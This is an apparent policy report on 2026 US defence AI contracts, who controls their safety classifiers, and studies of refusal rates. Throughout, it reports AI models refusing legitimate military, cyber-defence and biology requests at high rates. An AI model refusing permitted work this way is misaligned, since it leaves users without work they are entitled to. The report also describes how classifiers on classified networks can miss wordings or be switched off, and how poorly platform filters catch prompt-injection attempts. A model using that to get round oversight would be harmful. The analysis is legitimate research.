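| Permitted use | "All lawful purposes", consistent with law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols | Three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | The model can't power them at all |
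| Domestic surveillance | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including through purchased personal data (added March 2) | Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement |
| Safety stack | Nothing | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over it, and runs and updates the classifiers |
| Type of model | Nothing | No "guardrails off" models, and none without safety training |
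| Where it runs | Nothing | In the cloud only, not on devices in the field |
| OpenAI's staff | Nothing | Cleared engineers help the government, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
| Later changes in the law | One weapons directive, cited by its date | The limits stay at today's standards even if laws or policies change |

All the information about who controls the technical safeguards comes from the commentary. OpenAI lists this arrangement among what the agreement "includes", so unpublished clauses may well cover it. But outsiders can't check how any such clauses are worded, or whether the Pentagon can object to a particular classifier.

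The terms "all lawful purposes" and "full discretion" can conflict. If an OpenAI classifier blocked a lawful request to analyse a bombing, the Pentagon could argue that it had paid for any lawful use, and OpenAI could argue that it had full discretion over its safety stack. The quoted contract language mentions "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which would support OpenAI if the phrase includes the company's protocols, but it could equally mean the Pentagon's.

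Even so, OpenAI may have kept more practical power than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wanted a written limit that it couldn't enforce, while OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's standard but, by its own account, kept the ability to block requests.

OpenAI says the Pentagon already considers mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract makes this explicit. The Pentagon could accept such a clause without giving up its principle, since the clause is written only as a description of existing law. The March 2 language is more detailed and covers the use of purchased data, a kind of surveillance that people often worry is lawful. But it forbids only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking. One of Amodei's concerns was that a model might gather more about Americans than anyone had intended, which this wording doesn't obviously cover.

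The weapons clause is narrower than OpenAI's red line. It applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also requires testing of AI in autonomous systems before deployment, so it allows for such systems. OpenAI relies on the cloud restriction to rule out the remaining cases, arguing that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. The restriction makes such a use harder but perhaps not impossible, since a weapon with a good enough data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre.

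OpenAI's claim that its limits will outlast changes in the law also goes further than the quoted text. The contract cites the weapons directive by its date, January 25, 2023, which supports the claim for that directive. But it cites the surveillance laws only by name, and a court might read those references as including later amendments.

### OpenAI's claim about other developers

OpenAI defended its approach by saying that other AI labs "have reduced or removed their safety guardrails" in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It also said its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified use, "including Anthropic's".

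In Anthropic's case, the evidence partly supports this claim. "Reduced" is accurate because Claude Gov refuses less than the commercial model, its monitoring can't block anything, and Anthropic depended on its usage policy for the two disputed uses.

Claude Gov still has trained refusals and a monitor, however weak, so it would be wrong to say its safeguards were removed. But it would be just as misleading to credit Anthropic with a full safety stack on these networks. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deploying models there was limited to supplying them to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, granted after 18 months of vetting, so it could support classified projects, but the court's findings don't establish that it had engineers working on site.

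Amodei dismissed OpenAI's alternative, a safety layer it had reportedly agreed on with the Pentagon, as "safety theater" in an internal memo dated February 27, which The Information later published. He was writing about a competitor within hours of losing the Pentagon's business, and a day before OpenAI published any contract language. OpenAI was defending a deal it had just signed. Whether he was right depends largely on what OpenAI can run on a classified network.

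### Running a safety stack on a classified network

A developer serving commercial customers can run classifiers in its own data centre, change them at will and have its staff review what they flag. It cannot do this for a classified network, because every part of the safety system has to work from inside that network. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon has published a technical description of how this works under their agreement, but the basic requirements follow from how classified networks operate.

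Classifiers can screen a model on a classified network only if someone installs them on the same infrastructure as the model and routes every prompt and answer through them. They use scarce computing power, and the Pentagon would presumably want to test them before letting them block anything in an operation. Without them, the developer's only safeguard that can stop a request is the model's trained refusals, which was roughly the situation with Claude Gov.

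The developer also needs a way to update the classifiers. A classifier is a trained model, and users keep finding wordings it misses. On a commercial service, the developer can release a better version in a day. On a classified network, someone has to bring the new version in, and the Pentagon will probably test it first, as it does each new Claude model. Without a working route for updates, the classifier will keep missing the same wordings and raising the same false alarms. If it wrongly blocked reports of terrorist attacks, it would go on doing so until somebody replaced it or switched it off, and an office with urgent work would probably switch it off.

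Hegseth's 30-day target makes this harder. If the Pentagon replaces the model every few months, classifiers that lag behind will be checking the answers of a model they were never tested with.

Finally, someone with a security clearance has to read the classifiers' alerts, because the prompts that trigger them may be secret. A classifier can block single requests automatically, but people have to investigate patterns of use and decide whether doubtful requests were legitimate. If the developer has no cleared staff with access to the alerts, it can't learn of misuse that the classifiers failed to block. The government could review the alerts itself, but the developer would then depend on the government to report its own breaches.

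An analyst on a Secret network might ask a model to match a list of names against location data that the government has bought from a broker. This may be routine intelligence work if the names belong to foreign agents abroad, but OpenAI's contract forbids this kind of tracking if they belong to American protesters. A classifier can recognise the type of request, but the prompt may not show who the people are or what legal authority the analyst has. The classifier can block all such requests, including lawful ones, or let them through and raise an alert. A cleared reviewer could then ask the analyst's office for an explanation, but only if the reviewer is entitled to know about the case, which often requires more than a clearance.

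OpenAI says its set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. That claim seems too strong for surveillance unless its reviewers can see much more than the prompt. OpenAI doesn't say how many cleared people it has assigned, whether they can read prompts, or what happens if the Pentagon disagrees with them. It says it could terminate the contract after a violation, but it would first have to detect the violation.

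A developer with "full discretion" over software in someone else's secure data centre still depends on the operator to leave that software switched on. A contract can require this, but the developer needs people or records inside the network to know whether the operator is complying.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

While the Pentagon negotiated with individual developers, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the federal government, tried to settle who controls the safeguards for its own contractors with a standard clause. It issued a draft of the clause on March 6, 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic.

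GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Unlike Hegseth's memorandum, it addressed refusals directly. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the company providing the AI. But the clause did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

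In effect, the draft treated the layers of refusal differently. The clause would have overridden a usage policy, since it took precedence over any conflicting commercial terms. It would most likely also have overridden a content filter or a developer's classifier that blocked lawful requests as a matter of company policy. Trained refusals seemed to be unaffected because they are part of the model's weights. The law firm Gibson Dunn similarly interpreted the draft in *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026) as aimed at refusals added while a model is running, but warned that the distinction might be slight in practice.

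Amazon's adapter for Nova shows how thin the distinction was between retraining a model and adjusting it in other ways. The adapter makes the model refuse less without changing the original weights, so an agency could have argued that the exemption didn't apply and that Amazon had to provide an adapter. Amazon could have answered that training an adapter amounts to retraining. The draft offered no way to decide between these arguments.

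Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that GSA had not made clear what counts as a "discretionary policy". The law firm also argued that safety behaviour learned in training is hard to separate or disable. A company's decision to train a model not to help with malware is a policy, and arguably a discretionary one. No law requires most content filters, so a contractor that took the wording literally might have had to remove nearly all of them.

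The contractor would also have been responsible for companies it didn't control. A small reseller offering Claude or Gemini to an agency would have been promising that Anthropic or Google complied with the clause. The contractors' association CGP (2026) asked GSA to exclude AI tools that merely support a contractor's work and apply the clause only where AI directly produces what the government is paying for.

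Another paragraph, however, would have required contractors to report within seven days any change that materially reduced "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use or the quality of answers. GSA evidently expected some guardrails to remain and wanted to know if they were weakened. The paragraph didn't clearly cover changes that made them stricter, although those are more likely to stop an agency's work. The parties to an individual order could also have agreed to revise the rule on refusals, so an agency that wanted a strict filter on a public chatbot could have kept one.

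After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new version of its proposed clause on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) reports that the new version drops both contested provisions, the "any lawful purpose" licence and the ban on refusals. The government's licence now covers only the work defined in the contract and the product's commercially available features. An agency that buys a model with a built-in filter would get the filter with it. The June version was still a proposal, with comments due by August 3.

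GSA's later version could still affect some refusals, because it tightened the rules on political neutrality. Contractors would have to "ensure" that a model is truthful and doesn't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogma"; the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. The government could test models without warning, using benchmarks it need not disclose in advance. A model that declines to discuss a contested political subject might fail such a test even if the developer meant the refusal as a safety measure. Pullin and colleagues advise contractors to record which government-related questions their models decline, as evidence of the technical constraints the contractors worked under.

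## Spring 2026: How often filters and trained refusals block legitimate government work

The Pentagon and the AI companies had little data on refusals when they argued about them in early 2026. That spring, researchers published refusal rates for military questions, cyber defence and biological research. Their results suggest that an agency with no content filter would still get many refusals, mostly because of the model's training and sometimes because of the developer's own classifiers.

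### Military questions written by veterans

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test, which put 221 questions to 31 public models. US Army veterans wrote the questions without help from AI, and the main author had spent 20 years in the special forces. The researchers wanted questions that soldiers commonly ask but that a model might still flag as unsafe. They work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells language models to the military and benefits if general-purpose models look unsuitable.

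They scored the replies in two steps. A program searched each reply for words that often accompany a refusal, such as "sorry", "unable" or "policy". If it found one, a second AI model judged whether the reply was a refusal, a deflection or an admission that the model didn't know. The researchers had tried using only the judging model, but its safety training led it to mark complete answers as refusals because they contained unsafe content.

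The table gives results for the best-known models. Small remainders are cases where the model lacked the information.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 58.1% | 41.6% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% | 0% |
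| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 16.6% | 83.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 87.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Nova Pro | 5.0% | 91.3% | 3.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0% | 0% |

The refusal rates of the other 29 models fell between those of DeepSeek R1 and Nova 2 Lite. Deflections were rarer, and MiniMax M2 had the highest rate at 21.3%. GPT-5.2 answered about nine of the 221 questions.

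Nova 2 Lite refused veterans' questions about as often as it refused the hostile red-team prompts in Amazon's own test, where its refusal rate was 98.10%.

These rates don't measure how often a soldier would get a refusal in an ordinary week, because the veterans chose questions that were likely to be refused. A response counted as "answered" may still be wrong. The researchers haven't released the 221 questions, so outsiders can't check whether all of them are legitimate.

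FitzGerald and colleagues also used AI to make two larger test sets. For one, three models wrote 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Every public model answered a larger share of the variations than of the originals, and GPT-5.2's answer rate was 15.9% on the variations, compared with 4.2% on the originals. An agency that tests models on AI-written prompts may therefore underestimate how often they will refuse its staff's requests.

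The other set is less useful for judging refusals of legitimate work. The researchers asked a model to write military requests that a well-behaved assistant "should *refuse* to answer", then filtered out those that involved illegal activities. They acknowledge that many of the 1,047 resulting requests are unrealistic and some are impossible to answer. The models also ranked differently on the two sets. Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off answered 58.1% of the first set but 13.9% of this one, while Command R+, an older model from Cohere, went from 17.5% to 56.7%.

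### The layer behind these refusals

Platform filters probably caused few of the refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues accessed most of the models through Amazon Bedrock, which applies no guardrail by default, and they don't mention adding one. For the rest, they used the developers' own services or software they ran themselves, and they didn't test any models on Azure.

Their clearest evidence on this point comes from EdgeRunner's own EdgeRunner 20B, a version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b with further training on military material. The researchers ran it themselves, without a cloud platform, and it refused 96.7% of the questions, compared with 97.0% for the original gpt-oss-20b. The refusals must have come from the weights, and the military training had removed almost none of them. An agency that fine-tunes a model on its own manuals to reduce refusals could easily find that it refuses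 nearly as often as before.

The cause of the blank replies is harder to identify. The researchers attribute them to safeguards that run alongside the model, and suggest that these would be fairly easy to remove for a military customer. That explanation is consistent with how Claude works, since Anthropic's classifiers can return an empty reply, but a technical fault can also produce one. The stop reason attached to each reply might have shown which it was, but the researchers don't report it.

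If GPT-5.2 behaves the same way on Azure, turning off every filter with Microsoft's permission would have done little to get these questions answered. Switching to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have helped a good deal, though it also answered fewer than half.

FitzGerald and colleagues also removed many of the refusals from an open model directly, but the more they removed, the worse it performed on other military tasks. They conclude that the armed forces need models built without the relevant safety training from the start. EdgeRunner has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it also published a very poor result for its own 20B model, which makes the measurements more believable.

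### Telling the model that the work is authorised

Evidence from cyber defence suggests that an agency can make refusals more likely by trying to explain itself, for example by adding "this is an authorised government investigation" to each request.

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams protect live computer systems while professionals attack them. All the prompts came from defenders, so the researchers counted every refusal as a failure. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024 and since superseded.

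The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall. Claude refused most often (19.5%), then GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama (6.6%). The rate varied much more by task:

- **System hardening**, which means closing off weaknesses in a computer's settings: 43.8%
- **Malware analysis:** 34.3%
- **Vulnerability assessment:** 22.7%
- **Incident response:** 18.9%
- **Log analysis:** 0%

Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" drew refusals 2.72 times as often as other prompts (30.5% against 11.2%). The students wrote their prompts during the contest and nobody matched them in pairs, so the prompts with attack vocabulary may also have asked for riskier things. Campbell and colleagues, however, describe the two groups as equivalent in meaning.

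The models refused 21.8% of prompts that mentioned authorisation or the defender's role, such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of prompts that didn't. The researchers suggest this may be because a justification signals that the request is sensitive, or because the model has learned that people trying to trick it often claim to be authorised.

Under the second explanation, better wording can't fix the problem, because the model can't check the claim. If models accepted the claim as proof, people would make it falsely.

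The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When the researchers had an AI model remove the authorisation claims, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they seem to have rewritten only the prompts that a model had refused. Models often give different answers to the same prompt, so they might have answered some of the refused prompts on a second try without any change. A fair comparison would have required resubmitting the original prompts as well.

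The study's most striking finding is that half of the prompts with both attack vocabulary and an authorisation claim were refused, but this is based on very little data. The published percentages imply that only about one prompt in twenty contained the vocabulary, and that roughly ten prompts had both features.

The overall rates are probably too high as well. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, and they counted replies that gave only vague help as refusals. When three of them checked 200 replies by hand, they judged 35% to be refusals, while the program had flagged 50%. They treat their rates as upper bounds.

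An agency would normally declare its role in the system message, which the contest study didn't test. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a small scale, with 36 biology prompts and five models. It compared four setups. In one, the system message said that the user was "a credentialed biomedical researcher at a regulated institution" with an approved workflow. Another told the model to refuse when in doubt, and a third had no system message.

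Across the four versions, the overall refusal rates of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied by at most 6.7 percentage points. Both models refused every prompt about dangerous organisms or toxins, regardless of the system message. The other three models' rates varied by 26.7 to 86.7 points, mainly because the cautious instruction made them refuse more. An agency can easily make a model stricter through the system message, but these results give little sign that it can make a strict model more permissive.

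Authorisation is more likely to work if it reaches the system through the customer's account, as with Microsoft's approval for modified filtering and Amazon's adapter for Nova, so that analysts don't have to justify their requests in the prompt.

### Refusals and the law of war

"Any lawful use" is a legal standard, but a model's refusals may have little to do with the law. Developers train most models to decline requests that a general-purpose assistant shouldn't help the public with. The law of war, by contrast, permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters and forbids some acts that involve no violence in themselves, such as pretending to surrender.

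*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 models know the military's rules. The researchers are at Virginia Tech, and the US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work. They used Claude, GPT and Gemini models to help draft 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual and ethics regulation and a Marine Corps text on rules of engagement.

One question concerns a target whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage but probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive compared with the advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions. The two wrong answers are that any civilian death rules out the attack and that civilian deaths impose no limit.

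The models did well, with average scores ranging from 81.1% for the small Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. Refusals were rare. Most models refused no questions, and Qwen 3 Next 80B, which had the highest refusal rate, refused nine (1.7%).

Johns and colleagues kept refusals low by reviewing the questions by hand to avoid violence and by having the models only pick a letter. They attribute some of the remaining refusals to terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent", but with so few cases it's hard to be sure. They also counted any reply other than A, B or C as a refusal, which could include formatting mistakes.

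GPT-5 Mini scored 94.3% on the questions in *ARMOR 2025* and refused none of them, but FitzGerald and colleagues found that it refused 94.7% of the veterans' questions. The model's high score on the military's rules doesn't seem to determine what it will help a soldier with.

So civilian refusal training probably doesn't match the law of war very closely. These two studies can't prove this, since neither included requests for help with unlawful acts. A better test would use pairs of requests that differ only in legality, such as plans to attack an ammunition depot and a working hospital. If a model refused both, violence in general would be triggering its refusals, while if it helped with both, its refusal training would not protect against war crimes.

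In the Pentagon dispute, a refusal rate of 95% on ordinary military questions supports the complaint that civilian safeguards get in the way of lawful work. But a contract that allows "any lawful use" doesn't make the model better at distinguishing lawful requests from unlawful ones, and an agency that removes all refusals loses whatever crude protection they offered.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

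A low refusal rate may mean that a model distinguishes legitimate requests from dangerous ones, or that it helps everybody. Weidener and colleagues built a benchmark to tell these apart. They wrote 47 groups of three prompts about protein design, a field that matters to public health agencies and biodefence laboratories. Each group sets the same task for a harmless human protein, a target from a dangerous pathogen, and a target from something more tightly controlled, such as a toxin on the US government's list of select agents.

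They ran all 141 prompts five times on each of 19 models in May 2026. They also wrote 15 prompts that any well-behaved model should refuse, because these ask directly for help making something more harmful and have no defensive purpose.

To measure how well a model discriminates, the researchers used a statistic called Youden's J:

J = refusal rate on the highest-risk targets − refusal rate on the harmless targets

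A model would score 1 if it refused all of the first and none of the second, and 0 if it refused both at the same rate, including if it refused everything or nothing.

| Model | Refused, all 141 prompts | Refused, harmless targets | Refused, highest-risk targets | J | Refused, 15 clearly harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.234 | 100% |
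| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.667 | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 | 96.0% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.4% | 0% | 1.3% | 0.013 | 9.3% |

Kimi K2.6 looks like the most cautious model and Nova Pro like the most helpful, but they have nearly the same J because the target has little effect on how either one responds. Grok 4.20 has the best J and refuses about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7.

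But J is a flawed measure for government users because it treats every refusal on a highest-risk target as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. A biodefence laboratory that wants a protein to neutralise a toxin would find Grok's 81.7% refusal rate a serious obstacle. A better measure for that laboratory compares refusals of harmless prompts with refusals of the 15 clearly harmful ones. Weidener and colleagues also report this measure, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's score rises from 0.132 to 0.922 when it is used.

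Even then, the laboratory might not get what it needs. Gemini gave only partial help on 64.3% of the highest-risk prompts, leaving out important parts of the task and adding caveats, and a count of refusals does not include these responses.

Nova Pro's refusal rate also depended heavily on the subject. It refused 91.3% of the veterans' military questions but almost none of the biology prompts, even the harmful ones. An agency that rejected it as too strict after the military test would have found it far too lax on the biology test.

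Refusal rates for a single model vary just as widely across older benchmarks. *FalseReject* (2025) compares five sets of prompts designed to catch unnecessary refusals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 8.5% of one set and 58.1% of another, so a vendor could honestly quote either number.

Almost all of Claude's refusals in *RefusalBench* (99.8%) had the same stated reason, a safety policy, and all of its refusals on the 15 harmful prompts were blocks by Anthropic's service. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute Claude's high refusal rates to everything Anthropic adds around the model, and warn against treating them as a measure of the model's weights.

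Anthropic can loosen a classifier for an approved customer without retraining Claude, so these refusals may be easier to remove than GPT-5.2's refusals of military questions. The classifier refusals may also be absent from Claude Gov, whose real-time safeguards can't block anything. The commercial rates are a poor guide to what a national security agency would see.

### Error rates of the platforms' filters

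The refusal studies provide little evidence about the filters that Microsoft, Amazon and Google run. Published comparisons of those filters have widely different results, largely because they test the filters' ability to detect different things.

In its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, the consultancy Wavestone tested Amazon's Guardrails, Azure's Content Safety and Google's Model Armor at their default settings. All three had F1 scores above 80%. F1 combines two errors, missing harmful prompts and blocking harmless ones, in one number, so an agency can't tell from it how often the second occurs.

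*Poly-Guard* (2025) reports much worse results. Azure's filter caught 0.1% of conversations that break rules drawn from the EU's AI Act, and Amazon's caught 30.7%. But many of those violations probably fall outside the four categories that Azure's classifiers grade, so the results mostly show that the filters weren't built to enforce the Act.

Two comparisons report false positives (harmless text that the filter flags) and misses separately. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) covers hate speech and tests older text-moderation services from Amazon and Google, not the filters they now offer for AI models. *Comprehensive benchmark for prompt injection detection across languages* covers attempts to manipulate a model. It comes from GuardionAI, which ranks its own competing product first.

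| Test | Product | False positives | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Jigsaw dataset | Amazon (older service) | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| | Google (older service) | 58.4% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech, ToxiGen dataset | Amazon (older service) | 7.2% | 52.0% |
| | Google (older service) | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Hate speech, HateXplain dataset | Amazon (older service) | 46.3% | 20% |
| | Google (older service) | 78.2% | 4% |
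| Attempts to manipulate a model | Azure Prompt Shield | 2.4% | 72.1% |
| | Google Model Armor | 4.7% | 89.3% |
| | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 0.3% | 94.3% |

In the hate speech tests, Google's service flagged far more harmless text than Amazon's but missed less of the hateful text. Any filter must trade false alarms against misses, and a customer who changes a threshold changes that balance. In GuardionAI's test, all three platforms rarely flagged harmless prompts but missed most attacks. GuardionAI's own product missed fewer attacks (15.4%) but flagged 16.3% of harmless prompts, which would be intolerable for many offices.

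*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a study by Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, compared the built-in filters of three unnamed cloud platforms. The filters blocked some harmless content and missed some harmful content. They often flagged harmless code-review requests as malicious, but the filters on answers rarely blocked anything harmless. Government programmers might therefore run into a filter even if they never handle violent material.

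The main problem for an office that reads threats is correct flags, which none of these figures measure. When a filter flags a letter full of death threats as violent, a benchmark would count that as a success. Better accuracy therefore won't help this office, which needs a different filter setting.

### Changes between versions

A model that suits an agency's work can start refusing that work after an upgrade. In *RefusalBench*, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 23 more of the 141 prompts, and 21 of those concerned harmless human proteins. Refusals of the most dangerous prompts did not increase, because the earlier versions already refused all of them. Anthropic's classifiers seem to cause most of these refusals, so the change may have come from them rather than from the new model.

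On the veterans' questions, the newer models from OpenAI and Amazon refused more often than the older ones. GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%, compared with 87.3% for GPT-4.1, and Nova 2 Lite refused 98.2%, compared with 92.8% for the original Nova Lite. A model's settings can affect refusals as much as its version does. Grok 4.1 Fast refused twice as often with reasoning on as with it off, but on the 1,047 AI-written questions it refused more often with reasoning off.

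Hegseth's target of deploying new models within 30 days of release would bring such changes into military work several times a year. Whoever approves an upgrade would need a way to restore the old version if the new one refuses work that the old one did.

### Tests still missing on government systems

Except for EdgeRunner's, the models used in the four refusal studies are ones anyone can buy or download. None of the studies tested Claude Gov, a model on Azure Government with its filters turned off, or Nova with Amazon's adapter. Those are the systems on which a government customer has obtained fewer restrictions, so the studies don't show how much difference the approvals make.

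None of these studies sent the same prompts to one deployment with its platform filter on and then off. An agency approved for modified filtering could easily run a few hundred past requests under both settings and record the error code or stop reason for each failure. The difference between the two runs would show what the filter had blocked, and most of the remaining failures would come from the model or its developer's classifiers.

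The choice of requests would matter as much as the method. The veterans picked questions likely to trigger refusals, and the contest prompts came from students. A random sample of an agency's real requests would give the first fair estimate of how often refusals interrupt government work. People who know the job would then have to judge which of the refused requests were legitimate, since some refusals will be correct.

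The Pentagon may already have such figures, because it tests each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real work. It could publish the rates for broad types of task without revealing the prompts.

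## April to December 2026: Filters adjusted on request and the demand for fewer refusals

The Pentagon was negotiating over filters and refusals in its AI contracts while researchers were counting refusals in commercial models. In the last week of April 2026, it reached an agreement with Google to use Gemini on classified networks, and Google reportedly promised to change Gemini's safety settings at the government's request. In September, a lawsuit revealed a contract document in which the Pentagon sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates".

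### Google's classified agreement

Neither Google nor the Pentagon has published the contract. The Information, a technology news outlet, first reported its terms, and other outlets repeated them. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose", and Google has no "right to control or veto" the government's decisions, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Axios confirmed through its own source that the deal allows all lawful use but relied on The Information for the clause on safety settings.

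An Azure customer that wants its filters off has to apply to Microsoft, which can refuse. If the reports are right, Google's clause requires it to change the filters when the Pentagon asks. Google would also find it hard to delay, because the Pentagon could argue that leaving a filter in place against its wishes amounts to the veto that Google gave up.

The reports don't say who may make a request, how quickly Google must act, or whether a change would apply to one office or a whole network. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, had objected to having to call a company in real time to get an exception. If one of Google's filters blocks an officer's work, the officer may still have to call Google, though Google has promised in advance to grant the request.

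### What counts as a safety setting

Descriptions of the clause use different words for what Google must change. Axios refers to "safety settings". Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who opposed the deal, wrote that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request". Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research group LawAI, interpreted the clause more broadly, saying that Google has to remove technical safeguards within the models if they stop the government from doing something lawful (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*).

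Depending on which description is closest, Google's duty could be trivial or very large.

| What stops the request | Who can change it under Google's ordinary terms | Would the clause cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| The four adjustable filters | The customer's programmers | Yes, but a customer rarely needs to ask |
| No access to BLOCK_NONE, which gives scores without blocking | Google, for selected customers | Probably, since this is a setting |
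| The filter for sensitive personal information | Google only | Yes, if the clause covers every filter |
| The filter for child sexual abuse material | Google only | On the same reading, though few offices could have a proper reason to ask |
| Gemini's trained refusals | Google only, by changing the model | Only on Bullock's reading |

In Google's product, the safety settings are the thresholds on the four adjustable filters. A clause limited to those would give the Pentagon almost nothing, because ordinary customers already get recent Gemini models with these filters off. The negotiators may have meant something broader, Google's classified service may have stricter defaults than its commercial one, or the Pentagon's lawyers may have just wanted the promise in writing.

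The clause matters more for the personal-information filter. Suppose an analyst on a Secret network asks Gemini for a table listing a smuggling ring's members and their passport numbers, and the filter blocks the answer. A commercial customer would have to accept that, but the Pentagon could require Google to change the filter.

If the same analyst asks which of the ring's safe houses to raid first and Gemini itself refuses, no filter has blocked anything, so there is no setting to change. Google would have to train an adapter, as Amazon does for Nova, or supply a different version of Gemini. These refusals probably matter more to the Pentagon than filter blocks do. Gemini 3 Flash refused more than half of the veterans' military questions in FitzGerald and colleagues' test, and platform filters probably caused few of those refusals.

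The deal probably means that Google must adjust any filter around Gemini but need not retrain the model itself. "Settings" and "filters" are odd words for retraining, and Google describes the deal as access to its "commercial models", which doesn't sound like a promise to build a special one. On the other hand, a right to use Gemini for any lawful purpose is less useful if Gemini refuses half of the lawful requests. Without the text of the deal, this interpretation is an educated guess, and Bullock may be right.

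### Google's defence and its employees' objections

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that selling access to its commercial models with "industry-standard practices and terms" was a responsible way to support national security. The company says it still holds that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". According to Nolan, the agreement states that Google's technology "is not intended for" and "should not be used for" these purposes, but experts said this wording puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The phrase about human oversight may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case domestic mass surveillance with appropriate oversight would be consistent with Google's position.

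Google's defence is fairly good on lawful use, because OpenAI and xAI had already accepted that standard. It's weaker on the safety settings, because OpenAI describes the opposite arrangement in its own contract and nobody has reported a similar promise from another developer. It's therefore hard to see which industry standard Google was following.

Nearly 600 Google employees signed an open letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They feared the military would use the technology in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways". By early May the letter had around a thousand signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously. Turner wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

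The anonymous researcher argued that Google has not trained or evaluated its general-purpose models for surveillance or weapons, and that if it then changes the filters at the Pentagon's request, the military will be using an untested configuration unless somebody repeats the tests. The researcher conceded that today's models are too slow and too large to run on a drone, but was more worried that contracts like this one would set a precedent, and that companies would struggle to tighten the terms once more capable models arrived.

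In 2018 a similar protest led Google to let its contract lapse on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for targeting. This time Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that employees have less influence now because of layoffs and because Google shut down many of the internal mailing lists where they had organised.

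### Google's clause and OpenAI's "full discretion"

Google would have to change a classifier that blocked a lawful request on a classified network. OpenAI could refuse, by its own account, because it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack.

Bullock found no language about adjusting safety settings in the excerpts OpenAI published. He also thought those excerpts gave some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of domestic surveillance, which Google's deal lacks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

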